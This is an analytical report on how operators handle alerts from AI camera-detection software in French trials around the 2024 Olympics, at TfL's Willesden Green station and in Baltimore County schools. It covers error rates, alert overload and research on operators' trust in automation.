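When *b* is tiny, false alerts outnumber correct ones unless *f* is tiny too. For 79% of its alerts to be correct, as RATP recorded for intrusions, the software in the example could raise only about 24 false alerts in the million clips. If the software instead looked for something that occurred in only one of those clips, such as a person drawing a gun, about one alert in 1,100 would be correct.

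RATP's software produced about 60 correct intrusion alerts a day during the Olympics, many of them presumably for staff who were allowed to be on the track. Precision rises when events are this frequent. Some of the gap in precision between intrusions (79%) and abandoned objects (22%) may therefore exist because people enter forbidden areas more often than they leave bags behind. The benches and puddles show that the software was also worse at recognising objects, but we can't tell from precision alone how much worse.

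Nobody has the hit rate, which is needed to tell the two explanations apart. SNCF had planned to measure it but, according to Dumont and de La Gontrie, had no time to stage events or compare the alerts with recorded incidents.

### Fewer false alerts, more misses

These detectors typically score each possible event by how closely the picture resembles the training examples, and the software sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. A clear view of a person between the rails scores high. Someone crouching in the shadow of the tunnel mouth may score no higher than a bin bag blowing across the track, so a threshold high enough to exclude the bag would also exclude the person.

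The table continues the invented example of a million clips with 100 intrusions. The middle row is the case from the calculation above.

| Threshold | Intrusions reported | Intrusions missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50% |

At the high threshold, an operator would get about 17 alerts a day instead of more than 700, and half would be correct, so she would much prefer it. But the software would miss 40 people on the track. The right setting depends on how bad it is to miss someone compared with checking a false alert, which people have to judge. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both at once takes a better detector, a better camera position or more suitable training clips.

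French user organisations mostly chose high thresholds for crowds. The Comité d'évaluation says that they sometimes did so to avoid disturbing operators with false alerts. A typical density setting required more than ten people in the zone and more than five per square metre. Cannes received no density alerts during its film festival. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movement so high that the software reported nothing during the Olympics, after a single alert at an earlier Taylor Swift concert. SNCF had two crowd movement alerts across all its events, one of them false. The software could report a crowd movement when a group of people was walking calmly in the same direction.

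SNCF's perfect score for crowd density is weak evidence that the software detects dangerous crowds well. With a high enough threshold, almost any detector will be right the few times it sends an alert. A lower threshold might have shown whether the software detects a crowd while it is still building, when an operator could intervene.

### Software that describes what it detects

Camera software has long tried to detect most of the events on the French list. In *Video Intelligence as a component of a Global Security system*, Verdejo and Mercier-Laurent (2022) write that traditional programs could be useful for detecting line crossings, movement against the flow, crowds and abandoned luggage, but could not handle fights or thefts, which take more context to recognise. They add that false alarms had made the programs nearly useless in most control rooms, especially in large cities. As part of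 a remedy, they propose that software should describe scenes in ordinary language, which operators could correct and add to.

Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, could in principle produce this kind of description. In a footnote, the Comité d'évaluation says the newest tools seem to be moving in this direction, and it expects them to perform very well but be complex to regulate. The trial did not include any such system, so its error rates apply only to the Wintics and Videtics products of 2024.

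The most obvious change would be to the alert's wording, which might read "yellow cleaning bucket next to a bench" instead of "abandoned object". The user organisation could then filter out alerts about buckets before they reached an operator, which could have removed many of the 81 alerts about cleaning equipment that SNCF received during the Olympics. This would help only if the descriptions were accurate on ordinary station cameras, at night and in the rain. An independent test would have to run the old and new software on the same footage and count misses as well as false alerts, because if the software mislabelled a suitcase as a bucket, the filter would suppress a correct alert. Even with accurate descriptions, a system that looks for guns on thousands of cameras will send mostly false alerts unless its false-alarm rate is extremely low, because guns rarely appear.

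## How an operator checks an alert and passes it on

An alert prompts an operator to look at a camera, and its usefulness depends on what people do in the next few minutes. Suppose a message on an operator's screen gives the number of a metro platform camera and the word "intrusion". She has to notice the message, open the camera, find what triggered the alert and decide whether it matters. If it does, someone has to reach the platform while the person is still there. Even a correct alert is of no use if any of these steps fails. In the French trial, nearly all correct alerts went no further than the operator.

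### Noticing the alert and finding its cause

At the Paris police prefecture, alerts appeared silently. Operators told the Comité d'évaluation that they wanted a sound so that they would not have to keep looking at the alert screen. They also had to work with three different interfaces.

Alarms in industrial control rooms usually combine a sound, a flashing light and a message, according to the definitions in *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, a guide from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body. But a sound helps only while alerts are fairly rare. If one arrives every half minute, the operator will probably turn the volume down.

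SNCF's operators received alerts in the video management system they already used, where they could also open any of the company's fixed cameras in Paris-region stations. Cannes had not connected the detection software to its surveillance centre's system, and the detection server received pictures only from the cameras in the trial. An officer who wanted to see a place those cameras did not cover presumably had to ask a colleague in the centre.

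The live picture may show an empty track by the time the operator opens the camera, either because the alert was false or because the person has already gone. She replays the recording from a few seconds before the alert to find out which. RATP kept the trial's images for 24 hours so that operators could do this. She may still be unsure after the replay, since SNCF's operators did not always find it easy to see what had triggered the alert.

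Operators can use neighbouring cameras to check for the perspective error behind many false intrusion alerts, because a camera further along the platform shows where a passenger's feet are. RATP's operators routinely checked the adjacent cameras for this reason. These cameras don't need detection software, since the operator only has to view the footage. They may also show where an intruder went after leaving the track.

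If RATP's operators were still unsure, they checked in pairs and consulted the company's security control room. An officer in Cannes who was alone on shift during the film festival had no partner to ask. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, searching in pairs did not help people spot rare targets, but RATP's pairs had an easier task because they already knew which picture to look at and only had to agree on what it showed.

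### Deciding whether it matters

Once the operator has found a person on the track, she has to decide whether the person is allowed to be there. A high-visibility jacket suggests a maintenance worker, but anyone can buy one, so she may also need to check the work schedule or call the station.

SNCF classed an abandoned object as potentially relevant if its contents were hidden, as in a suitcase or an opaque bin bag, or if it was dangerous in itself, like a gas cylinder. It classed objects with no contents or visible contents as irrelevant, which excluded buckets, brooms, posts and cleaning machines. An operator can apply this rule in seconds, but nearly every piece of luggage counts as potentially relevant.

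A quick check matters a lot when the object is a suitcase. SNCF has 20 minutes after someone discovers an abandoned object to investigate its surroundings. Each year about 14,000 such objects lead staff to set up a security perimeter, which can stop trains. If the operator replays the recording and sees who put the suitcase down, staff can look for the owner, who is probably still in the station. SNCF and RATP both told the committee that the software makes this possible. They may well be right, but the trial did little to show it, since so many of the alerts concerned benches and puddles.

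If the operator decides an alert is of no interest, she dismisses it. A wrong dismissal is hard to discover later, because no patrol goes to the spot and nobody reports back. The software had no button for pausing the analysis on a camera, so the operator had to ask an administrator to stop further alerts about the same bench.

### Sending someone and keeping the log

RATP's operators did not send anyone to a station. They reported the camera and the type of event to the security control room, where staff decided whether to act. RATP chose this arrangement because the control room had little space for more screens. It also spared the control room more than 2,000 interruptions during the Olympics. But a second person has to open the camera and understand the scene again while the intruder is walking away.

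Someone also has to be close enough to respond. If a person crosses the rails and the nearest guard is several minutes away, even a correct alert is useless. SNCF therefore did not use the software in stations where nobody could intervene in time. It also left out the stations near the Stade de France, because railway security staff and police already covered them well. The software was most useful in places with too few staff to see everything but enough to respond.

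At the Olympic rowing site at Vaires-sur-Marne, police used the software to watch a large, uninhabited area where no patrol was permanently stationed. When an alert came in, they could send a drone to look first, and officers on bicycles could get there fairly quickly. According to the committee, RATP halved the time between an alert and an intervention. But few of its alerts led to an intervention, so this improvement is probably based on a small number of cases.

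Afterwards, the law requires the operator to record the alert and what she did about it. Wintics's product could not generate this log automatically, so the prefecture's operators kept a spreadsheet alongside their other tools and found it a considerable burden. Officers in Cannes kept a register by hand during the festival and got an electronic log only for later events.

The log also supplies most of the trial's figures. If an operator writes "intrusion, no action", nobody can tell later whether she saw a worker, saw nobody or was too busy to look. The outcome is missing too unless she adds what the patrol found.

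Official records may leave out the software. In the one SNCF case that led to a formal offence report, an alert drew an operator's attention to a person in a closed tunnel, and she called the railway's security service. The report names the operator who witnessed the offence and does not mention the software. This is accurate, since the operator saw the offence on live pictures, but anyone studying such reports would conclude that the software had played no part.

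### From 2,085 alerts to 14

RATP counted how many of its Olympic alerts were correct and how many were operationally relevant. The number of relevant alerts matches the number that operators passed on to the security control room.

| Event | All alerts | Technically correct | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 2 |
| Crowd density | 346 | 305 | 1 |
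| Total | 2,085 | 1,569 | 14 |

About 0.7% of all alerts, or one in 149, were operationally relevant. This total includes the 516 false alerts, which operators also had to check. A footnote in the committee's report gives the starting number as 1,569 "alerts", but that counts only the correct ones.

Technical errors explain little of this narrowing. Without any false alerts, operators would have made about a quarter fewer checks, but they would still have checked 1,569 alerts to find 14 relevant ones, or one in 112. The others concerned real events that nobody needed to act on, such as staff working in the tunnels. To avoid those alerts, the software would need information that a camera doesn't provide, such as who is allowed on the track that night.

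Precision is a poor guide to usefulness. Only one in 346 crowd density alerts was relevant, although most were correct, while two in 193 abandoned object alerts were relevant even though most were false. That was a slightly higher share than for intrusions. With so few relevant alerts, the ranking of alert types could easily change at the next event.

RATP attributes the low number to the many security and event staff already in its stations during the Games, who would have dealt with a blocked exit or a suspicious bag without waiting for a call. This is plausible, but RATP wants to keep the software, and the explanation suits that aim. During the Paralympics, operators passed on 7 of 472 alerts. If those 472 again include only correct alerts, the share rose only from 0.9% to 1.5%.

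SNCF also found few of its alerts about abandoned objects relevant. Of its 270 Olympic alerts, only 21 (8%) remained after false alerts and cleaning equipment were excluded. This rate isn't directly comparable with RATP's 1%, because the two companies defined relevance differently. SNCF could count a closed suitcase as relevant because of the kind of object it was, whereas RATP counted cases that an operator had passed on. None of SNCF's 21 relevant alerts led to an intervention.

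Operators in other industries also dismiss most of their systems' alerts. Stanton reports in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that Kragt and Bonten found in 1983 that operators acted on only 7% of the alarms in their study. RATP's share was about a tenth of that. The comparison is loose because the RATP figure includes only cases that went to another room, while a plant operator can often act from her chair.

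### How many interventions followed

SNCF reported seven interventions in the whole trial, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. Three took place before the Olympics, three during them and one during the Paralympics. SNCF's six events produced 1,552 alerts, or about 220 for every intervention. In 2024 the interior ministry committed roughly €229,000 to SNCF's part of the contract, and SNCF had to repay that money. The cost per intervention was about €33,000, excluding the operators' time.

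An average like this is a poor guide to what a single intervention may be worth. One of the seven concerned a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. After an alert, an operator saw the person and notified station security, and the police made an arrest further along. SNCF says the person had crawled under a locomotive, and that an accident could have disrupted trains to London for hours. The object found during the Paralympics, also at the Gare du Nord, led to a security perimeter and a visit from a dog team.

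RATP says that 62 operational interventions were based directly on an alert. The Comité d'évaluation also counts 62 cases, but says that operators passed these to the security control room for a further check and that only a few led staff to intervene. The committee's account is more credible because it distinguishes between a call to the control room and a visit to the platform. The committee printed RATP's claim in a chapter of statements by the software's users, without endorsing them.

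The Olympics and Paralympics account for only 21 of the 62 cases. If the counts are consistent, the other 41 came from RATP's six shorter tests. Perhaps the stations had fewer guards on those days, or operators who were new to the software passed on more alerts.

The prefecture's figures have the same problem. It recorded 431 alerts during the Paralympics and says that 55 of them, or 13%, allowed the command room to trigger an action. The committee attributes only one intervention to the prefecture's use of the software, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. The committee was counting situations that needed an intervention and that nobody would have detected otherwise, a much stricter test than "an action".

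Across four events in Cannes, one alert sent officers to the spot. The software reported a weapon at the Christmas market funfair, and municipal police found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a stall. The operator was probably right to send them, because a blunt sword can look sharp on a screen and the check took only a few minutes of two officers' time.

The committee argues that the low number of interventions is not enough to judge the software by, because checking an alert can itself help prevent an incident. RATP similarly reports that repeated alerts about people on the tracks revealed dangerous habits it had not fully known about, and that it arranged security measures in response. These points have some merit, but a check that finds a real suitcase harmless and one that finds only a bench both count as zero interventions, so we can't tell from the figures how much prevention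 took place. And if the main benefit is knowing where to post guards in the future, a short survey of recorded footage might provide it without live alerts.

### One officer and 119 alerts an hour

During the Cannes film festival, from 14 to 26 May 2024, the town's software raised 37,194 alerts on 17 cameras. One municipal police officer was on duty at a time, day and night. The alerts averaged 119 an hour, or one every 30 seconds.

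The officers handled 25,639 of the 37,194 alerts, and nobody handled the other 11,555. Even without breaks or note-taking, they had at most 44 seconds per alert, on average, to open the camera, replay the recording and decide. None of the alerts they handled required anyone to go to the scene.

The French user organisations had very different loads:

| User organisation and period | Alerts | Days | Alerts per day | Cameras analysed at a time |
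|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannes, film festival | 37,194 | 13 | 2,861 | 17 |
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | 20 | 104 | 300 |
| SNCF, six events | 1,552 | 56 | 28 | up to 300 |

The number of cameras evidently doesn't determine the load. Cannes had a small fraction of SNCF's cameras but about a hundred times as many alerts per day. The products, places and settings all differed, so the table doesn't show which caused the difference. Cannes later raised its thresholds and chose its cameras more carefully, and officers then found the load much easier to manage.

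A user organisation can estimate how many people it needs to check alerts by multiplying the alerts per hour by the minutes each check takes and dividing by 60. If a proper check takes two minutes (an invented figure), Cannes would have needed four officers at any given time who did nothing but check alerts. SNCF's shifts during the Games ran from 6:30 a.m. to 2:00 a.m., so at 28 alerts a day its operators would have received about 1.4 an hour and spent less than three minutes of each hour on them. SNCF accordingly added no staff for the software.

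Alerts tend to come together, for example when a concert ends and thousands of people enter a station, so an operator who averages three minutes of work per hour may get all of it at once. The transport companies see most intrusions at night, but SNCF's shifts left a gap between 2:00 and 6:30.

Other industries have benchmarks for how many alarms an operator should get. The best known is in publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industrial body. An operator in a steadily running plant should get, on average, less than one alarm every ten minutes, and no more than ten in ten minutes after a major disturbance. *A simple way to know if your alarm management system is doing*, from the equipment maker ABB, simplifies the American standard ISA-18.2 to a similar rule of thumb of about six alarms per operator per hour.

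Officers in Cannes received an average of about 20 alerts every ten minutes, twenty times the EEMUA figure for normal operation. IChemE defines an "alarm flood" as a rate that an operator can no longer manage effectively, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. By that standard, the average officer in Cannes faced an alarm flood for the whole festival. The alert rate at SNCF stayed far below the EEMUA figure, which equals six an hour.

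It is unclear whether sites can meet this widely used benchmark. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) calls the recommended rates aggressive and says that plants' ability to attain them still needed to be confirmed. An earlier survey had found an average of about five alarms every ten minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide to human error in industry, also says that many hazardous sites are likely to struggle to meet the EEMUA figures. Lloyd's Register's *Alarm management volume 2* applied the same targets to eleven ships and found too many alarms during disturbances and an overwhelming number of alarms with little practical value.

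It is also unclear how well a rule for refineries fits a command room. In a plant, an alarm is supposed to mean that the operator has to act on a problem. Only 14 of RATP's 2,085 alerts came close to that. Checking a camera alert may take longer than reading a pressure gauge, because the operator has to search the picture and compare several angles, but she usually has nothing more to do afterwards. The benchmark is good enough to show that Cannes was overloaded, but a town can't use it to decide whether five alerts an hour is fine and fifteen is too many.

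Even a few alerts take up staff time if someone has to sit and wait for them. The prefecture said it had to free one operator full time for this, which was difficult during busy events. SNCF avoided this by sending alerts to operators who were already on shift, but those operators then have to divide their attention between the alerts and their other work.

### Willesden Green: alerts for someone with another job

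Transport for London (TfL) tried this on a larger scale, with staff who were not camera operators. From October 2022 to September 2023, it tested detection software at Willesden Green, a busy but thinly staffed Underground station. The alerts went to the customer service supervisors who ran the station, according to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*.

The supervisors needed their office's only desktop screen for other programs, including one that tracks trains, so TfL mounted a large iPad beside it to show the alerts. A supervisor could open an alert, look at one or more still images and choose one of three buttons. "Invalid" meant the software was wrong. "Valid (No Action Required)" meant it was right but nothing needed doing, for instance because a member of staff had walked through a closed gate. "Valid (Action Required)" meant it was right and someone needed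 to act. Supervisors could therefore separate technical from operational false positives as they checked each alert, whereas the French organisations had to work out their own ways of doing this.

The software raised more than 44,000 alerts. It closed about 25,000 of them automatically and sent more than 19,000 to supervisors, an average of 55 a day. Most of the automatic closures must have been for fare evasion, which produced over 26,000 alerts. TfL and the unions had agreed not to send fare evasion alerts to station staff, because confronting passengers could lead to violence.

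Supervisors acknowledged over 60% of the alerts they received, including 63% of those for crime and antisocial behaviour but only 36% of safeguarding alerts, which included people leaning over the platform edge or sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes. TfL had based some of the time limits for these alerts on past suicide attempts. Supervisors may have acted on some of the other 64% of safeguarding alerts, since they could respond without touching the iPad. TfL reports a large increase in announcements asking passengers to step back from the yellow line, and a supervisor can make one without leaving the office or sending anyone.

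Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days after they arrived, which pushed up the average response time. TfL then set the system to close any alert automatically after an hour without a response. This would lower the average by excluding the slowest responses, but it didn't make anyone look at a camera sooner. A manager who saw only the new average could easily think that staff were checking alerts faster.

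TfL switched off several types of alert because they were a nuisance, even though they were correct. The software was very good at detecting litter, even newspapers and paper cups, which frustrated staff because the station already had a cleaning schedule. It also reported the train driver at a platform gate every time a train ended its journey there. Night supervisors knew who was in the station, so they asked TfL to switch off every alert except those for people on the track.

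TfL had agreed with the unions that using the system would be voluntary and that managers would not use it to measure staff performance. Of the 25 supervisors and managers who used it, some did so on every shift, while others worked at the station so rarely that they forgot their login details. The share of alerts that staff acknowledged fell towards the end of the trial. TfL concluded that it should consider making the system an essential part of the supervisors' equipment. That might improve the response rate, but it wouldn't give supervisors more time. In a later trial at Custom House, on the Docklands Light Railway, alerts about people and objects on the track go to control centre staff, according to Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms*.

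### Baltimore County: a cancelled alert that still brought the police

The danger at Willesden Green was that nobody would respond to an alert, while armed police in Baltimore County, Maryland, responded to one after the reviewers had cancelled it.

The county's public schools use a gun detection product called Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. When the software detects an object that looks like a firearm, trained staff in the school system's safety department review the picture and validate or cancel the alert. They call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

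Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline for the evening of 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert raised an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
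- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police pointed guns at Taki Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. Allen, a 16-year-old student, had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that the police found an empty Doritos bag. He told a local station that he had wondered whether he was about to die, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

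The software made the first mistake, although the school system and an Omnilert spokesperson said it had worked as intended. The Baltimore Banner reported that the spokesperson blamed the lighting and other problems with the image. Allen, who said police had shown him the picture, thought it looked like a bag of chips.

Three people looked at the picture and reached the right decision within two minutes, but their decision only stopped the alert inside Omnilert. The principal had also received the alert and could still reach the police through the school's officer. She called eleven minutes after the reviewers cancelled the alert, and the timeline doesn't make clear whether she had seen the cancellation by then.

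The message also became more alarming as it was passed on. The software had reported a possible gun, and the reviewers had decided that it wasn't one, but the officers heading to the school had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. They didn't know that the detection was uncertain or that the alert had been cancelled, so they prepared for an armed suspect. A dispatcher who had asked where the report came from and whether anyone had reviewed the picture might have stopped or slowed the response.

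A similar mistake could happen in any room where more people receive an alert than are responsible for checking it. RATP's arrangement lowers this risk because an operator checks each alert before passing it to the security control room. However, this means that the people who can act learn of a real emergency a little later. For a possible gun in a school, some administrators may not accept even a two-minute delay. If the alert goes out before it is checked, any cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, and someone has to make sure that they have read it.

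Baltimore County chose to rely mostly on training. Its schools plan to remind staff every year what the notifications are for, and principals with concerns are to contact the safety director or the director responsible for schools. The police said they would remind school officers of the evening procedure. The announced changes don't alter the notifications, so a principal may still learn of a possible gun before anyone has reviewed the picture. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Students waited elsewhere while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

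## How operators come to trust or distrust the alerts

Each alert an operator checks affects what she expects from the next one. After ten alerts set off by benches and puddles, she will probably expect another false alarm. If one of the ten showed a person crawling under a locomotive, she may tolerate the false alarms. Her expectations affect how quickly she opens the camera, and whether she opens it at all when she is busy.

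### What operators base their trust on

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, is a standard account of trust in machines. They treat trust as an attitude that guides behaviour without fully determining it, and say people judge a machine by its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why it was built).

Performance is how well the software has done so far. For track alerts, the operator might remember how often she checked and found somebody between the rails. Process is how the software works and whether this suits the task. If she knows that it compares outlines with a zone drawn on a flat picture, she can see why a passenger near the platform edge triggered an alert and expect the same at rush hour. Purpose is what the software is for. An operator who thinks her employer bought it to prevent deaths on the track will probably trust it more than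 one who suspects that managers want to time her work. Transport for London had to settle that last point with the unions before its trial at Willesden Green.

Lee and See recommend that operators' trust match what the software can do, separately for each function. This is difficult when one product does several things. RATP's intrusion alerts, for example, were technically correct far more often than its alerts about abandoned objects. An operator with a single opinion of "the AI" would be too suspicious of the intrusion alerts or too trusting of the abandoned-object alerts.

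Distrust can also be hard to undo. An operator who has stopped opening the camera feed no longer finds out when an alert is correct, so she may keep distrusting the alerts even after technicians have improved the settings.

### Why false alerts and misses have different effects

In the early 2000s, the psychologist Joachim Meyer linked compliance and reliance to different kinds of error. Compliance, or acting on an alert, should depend on how often alerts are correct, so false alerts should reduce it. Reliance, or relaxing while the software is silent, should depend on how often silence is correct, so misses should reduce it.

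Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge designed to be hard to read. When the needle left the permitted range, which changed in every trial, they had to press a key. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

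One group had no help with the gauge. In the other three, a synthetic voice announced failures. For the first of these, it was always right. For the second, it announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alerts, so 56% of its alerts were correct. For the third, it never gave a false alert but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had answered correctly.

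| Group | Time to report a failure after a correct alert | Agreed with correct alerts | Agreed with correct silence | Agreed when the voice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | – | – | – |
| Voice always right | 0.41 s | 96% | 93% | – |
| Many false alerts | 1.69 s | 93% | 92% | 35% |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 100% | 82% | 5% |

Students whose voice alert system missed most failures still responded to its alerts as fast as students with a perfect system. They didn't assume that silence meant all was well, though, and detected 95% of the failures it missed. This fits Meyer's analysis, which predicts that misses lower reliance (trusting the system when it is silent) but not compliance (responding when it gives an alert).

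False alerts did more damage. After a correct alert, students in that group took four times as long to respond as those with the perfect voice, and nearly twice as long as those with no voice. They still reported 93% of the announced failures, so they were probably checking the gauge before answering rather than ignoring the voice. But they also accepted about a third of the false alerts, and overall they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no voice.

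The division did not hold when the voice was silent. In the group with false alerts, silence always meant that the gauge was fine, so the students could have given the joystick their full attention. Yet they steered worse than the group with the perfect voice, even in trials without an alert or a failure, apparently because they were still watching the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that this happened because a false alert is hard to overlook, whereas people may notice a miss late or never. Someone who keeps seeing the software make obvious mistakes may start to think it is unreliable in general. The many interruptions could also have disrupted the steering by themselves. The students may also have watched the gauge so that they could answer the next alert quickly, but their slow answers make this less likely.

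Other experiments had similar results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones with a similar warning system. As Dixon and colleagues summarise the results, frequent false alerts drew people's eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, although the experiment was too small to settle the matter. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler later found, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, that participants' reliance (assuming all was well when there was no alert) depended partly on how often alerts were correct, but their compliance (acting on alerts) did not depend on how often silence was correct.

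False alerts seem to reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. The size of these effects in a command room is harder to predict. Each of Dixon's groups had only eight students, one of whom the researchers excluded for very poor steering. Half the trials also contained a failure, whereas an operator may watch a platform for weeks without seeing anyone on the track.

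Command rooms also have no signal to tell an operator that the software has missed something. In the invented example of a million one-minute clips, the high threshold missed 40 of the 100 people on the track, but only about one silent clip in 25,000 contained a missed person. An operator would see false alerts every day but would almost never find a miss by sampling the silent cameras, so she could easily come to rely on a detector that misses two intruders in five.

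Some of the French user organisations did look for incidents that the software had missed. The Comité d'évaluation says that SNCF went through the incident reports sent to its command post and found none that the software should have detected with its settings at the time. Dumont and de La Gontrie, however, say that SNCF had no time for such a comparison. This check could only reveal incidents that somebody had reported. At the Olympic rowing site in Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering a detection zone. When the committee asked whether any other patrols had gone there that day, the prefecture checked and found only those two. This is good evidence, but it covers only one place on one day.

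### Do operators stop responding?

Researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect when people respond late, or not at all, to correct alerts because they have received so many false ones. In Dixon's experiment, the delay was large but the drop in responses was small. The Comité d'évaluation writes that too many false alerts make operators lose trust, though it did not measure this.

The effect doesn't always appear in real workplaces. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined nearly 500 alerts warning American air traffic controllers that aircraft were getting too close. About 45% were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered in centres where false alerts were more common, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were correct or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's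 course before the alert came.

This is probably less reassuring for command rooms than it looks. Air traffic controllers are already following the aircraft, so they can often tell at once whether an alert is false. A camera operator usually hasn't seen the platform before the alert and has to open the camera to find out, so if she starts skipping alerts, she can't skip only the false ones.

The kind of false alert an operator gets also matters. In a driving simulator, Lees and Lee (2007) compared collision warnings that had no apparent reason with warnings about something real that turned out to be harmless. The unexplained warnings lowered drivers' trust and compliance, while the understandable ones raised them. A maintenance worker on the track is a harmless but understandable cause, whereas an alert set off by a reflection on the floor may seem to have no cause. During the Olympics, RATP's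 operators checked more than 1,500 alerts that were correct but required no action. If they reacted like the drivers, many of these alerts may have shown them that the software worked, even though checking them wasted their time.

A review by Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that warning systems that were right less than about 70% of the time tended to leave people worse off than having no system. Dixon's two faulty voices were right in 60% of the trials. But the 70% rule of thumb is of little use to someone buying camera software, because it counts correct silences as well as correct alerts. At the medium threshold, the software in the invented track example classifies 99.9% of the clips correctly, but only 8% of its alerts are correct, and operators would judge it mostly by its alerts.

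### Telling operators how sure the software is

Operators who check every alert with the same care spend as much time on the weakest as on the most certain. One remedy is to show them how confident the software is in each alert. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2009) argued in *Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems* that real surroundings were too complex for fully automatic surveillance, but that the same techniques could already be valuable as parts of a larger system.

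The same three researchers tested this kind of arrangement in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* (2013), the laboratory study closest to a camera operator's work. They built a simulated system that helped people detect and track things on camera and gave them different levels of information about its own confidence. They also examined the effects of the system's accuracy and the task's difficulty. They measured how far people relied on the system, how demanding they found the work and, by giving them a second task, how much attention they had to spare.

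When the confidence information was reliable, people found the work significantly less demanding and had more attention left for the second task. Dadashi and colleagues conclude that feedback about confidence and accuracy is an important way to show users the state of the software. A lighter workload would help an operator who handles alerts alongside other duties, but it doesn't by itself mean that she detects more.

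The result also depends on whether the confidence values are reliable. In a simulation, researchers can make sure that high confidence goes with correct alerts. Real software may report high confidence for the wrong reason. For example, it would probably report high confidence for a passenger at the platform edge whose head appears over the rails, because the camera has a clear view of her. Before operators could use confidence values to decide which alerts to check first, a command room would have to compare those values with the results of its own alert checks.

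The two French products gave operators no confidence value. They could mark the cause of an alert in the picture, but only technicians saw these marks, during calibration. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the user organisations disagreed about whether operators should see them too. RATP was interested. SNCF preferred operators to analyse the picture without being influenced by the software, and the Cannes police also wanted officers to stay active. A box around a bench would quickly explain a false alert. But with the passenger at the platform edge, a box might draw the operator's attention to her head when the operator needs to look at her feet.

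Training is another way to help operators understand the alerts. *Hybrid Security Systems* (2024), an experiment on surveillance with and without help from AI, compared trained and untrained people. With AI, both groups worked faster and detected more, but only the untrained group made more mistakes. Yet it was in this group that AI raised trust and confidence. People may therefore report more trust while making more errors, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that show staff are satisfied.

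French operators received little training in the software. The Comité d'évaluation reports about an hour of training at RATP, a two-hour module at the Paris police prefecture, and three two-hour modules at SNCF, which covered data protection and ethics as well as the tool itself. In Cannes, the supplier trained users for a day at each event. The committee found the technical part fairly brief everywhere and attributes this to the software being easy to learn, although learning when the alerts tend to be wrong is much harder than learning to operate the software.

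### What French staff said

RATP and SNCF staff told visiting members of the Comité d’évaluation that the software was simple to use, and they approved of its effect on their working conditions. Almost all of them wanted it to become permanent. Staff at the prefecture and in Cannes also favoured it, but less strongly. The number of alerts, most of them irrelevant, had discouraged some of these staff during the first tests.

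An SNCF video patroller (the company's term for an operator) told the committee on 21 April 2024, during one of the early tests, that the tool was "always worth having". False alerts didn't bother him, partly because he always understood why they had happened, and this understanding helped him trust the tool. He was used to the cameras and could presumably recognise a reflection or a badly placed zone.

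His colleagues did not always find the cause so easily, and opinions of the abandoned-object alerts were more mixed. These alerts were false much more often than the intrusion alerts, so operators seem to have distinguished between the two. In an internal poll, five of six video patrollers wanted the trials to continue.

SNCF's operators also received fairly few alerts. A false alert that takes two minutes to check on a quiet shift is easier to forgive than one in Cannes, where a new alert arrived every half minute. The patroller's patience may be due as much to his workload as to the software.

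According to the Comité d'évaluation, a questionnaire at RATP after the Olympics showed strong interest in the software and in how the company had organised the work. RATP had trained about thirty people to use the software. They could call the project team on a hotline and record malfunctions in a register, and the technical team analysed each one. Operators who learn why the software went wrong, and see someone working on it, can judge it on more than the number of false alerts.

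Most of the complaints at RATP were that the software did too little. Staff regretted that they couldn't use it just outside the stations, and one wanted it to identify illegal street vendors. Others wanted it to detect fights or follow a person without biometric analysis. SNCF's operators also wanted it to detect violence and damage, and to search for people automatically in real time. These wishes suggest that staff believed in the software's purpose, but they are much weaker evidence of whether staff believed the alerts they were getting.

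The prefecture's operators were more reserved. One told the committee during the Olympics, "Maybe it's the future, not the present." The committee thought many of his colleagues probably agreed. The operators regretted that the law allowed the software only for exceptional events, because they expected it to be more useful in daily work or when a demonstration suddenly changes direction.

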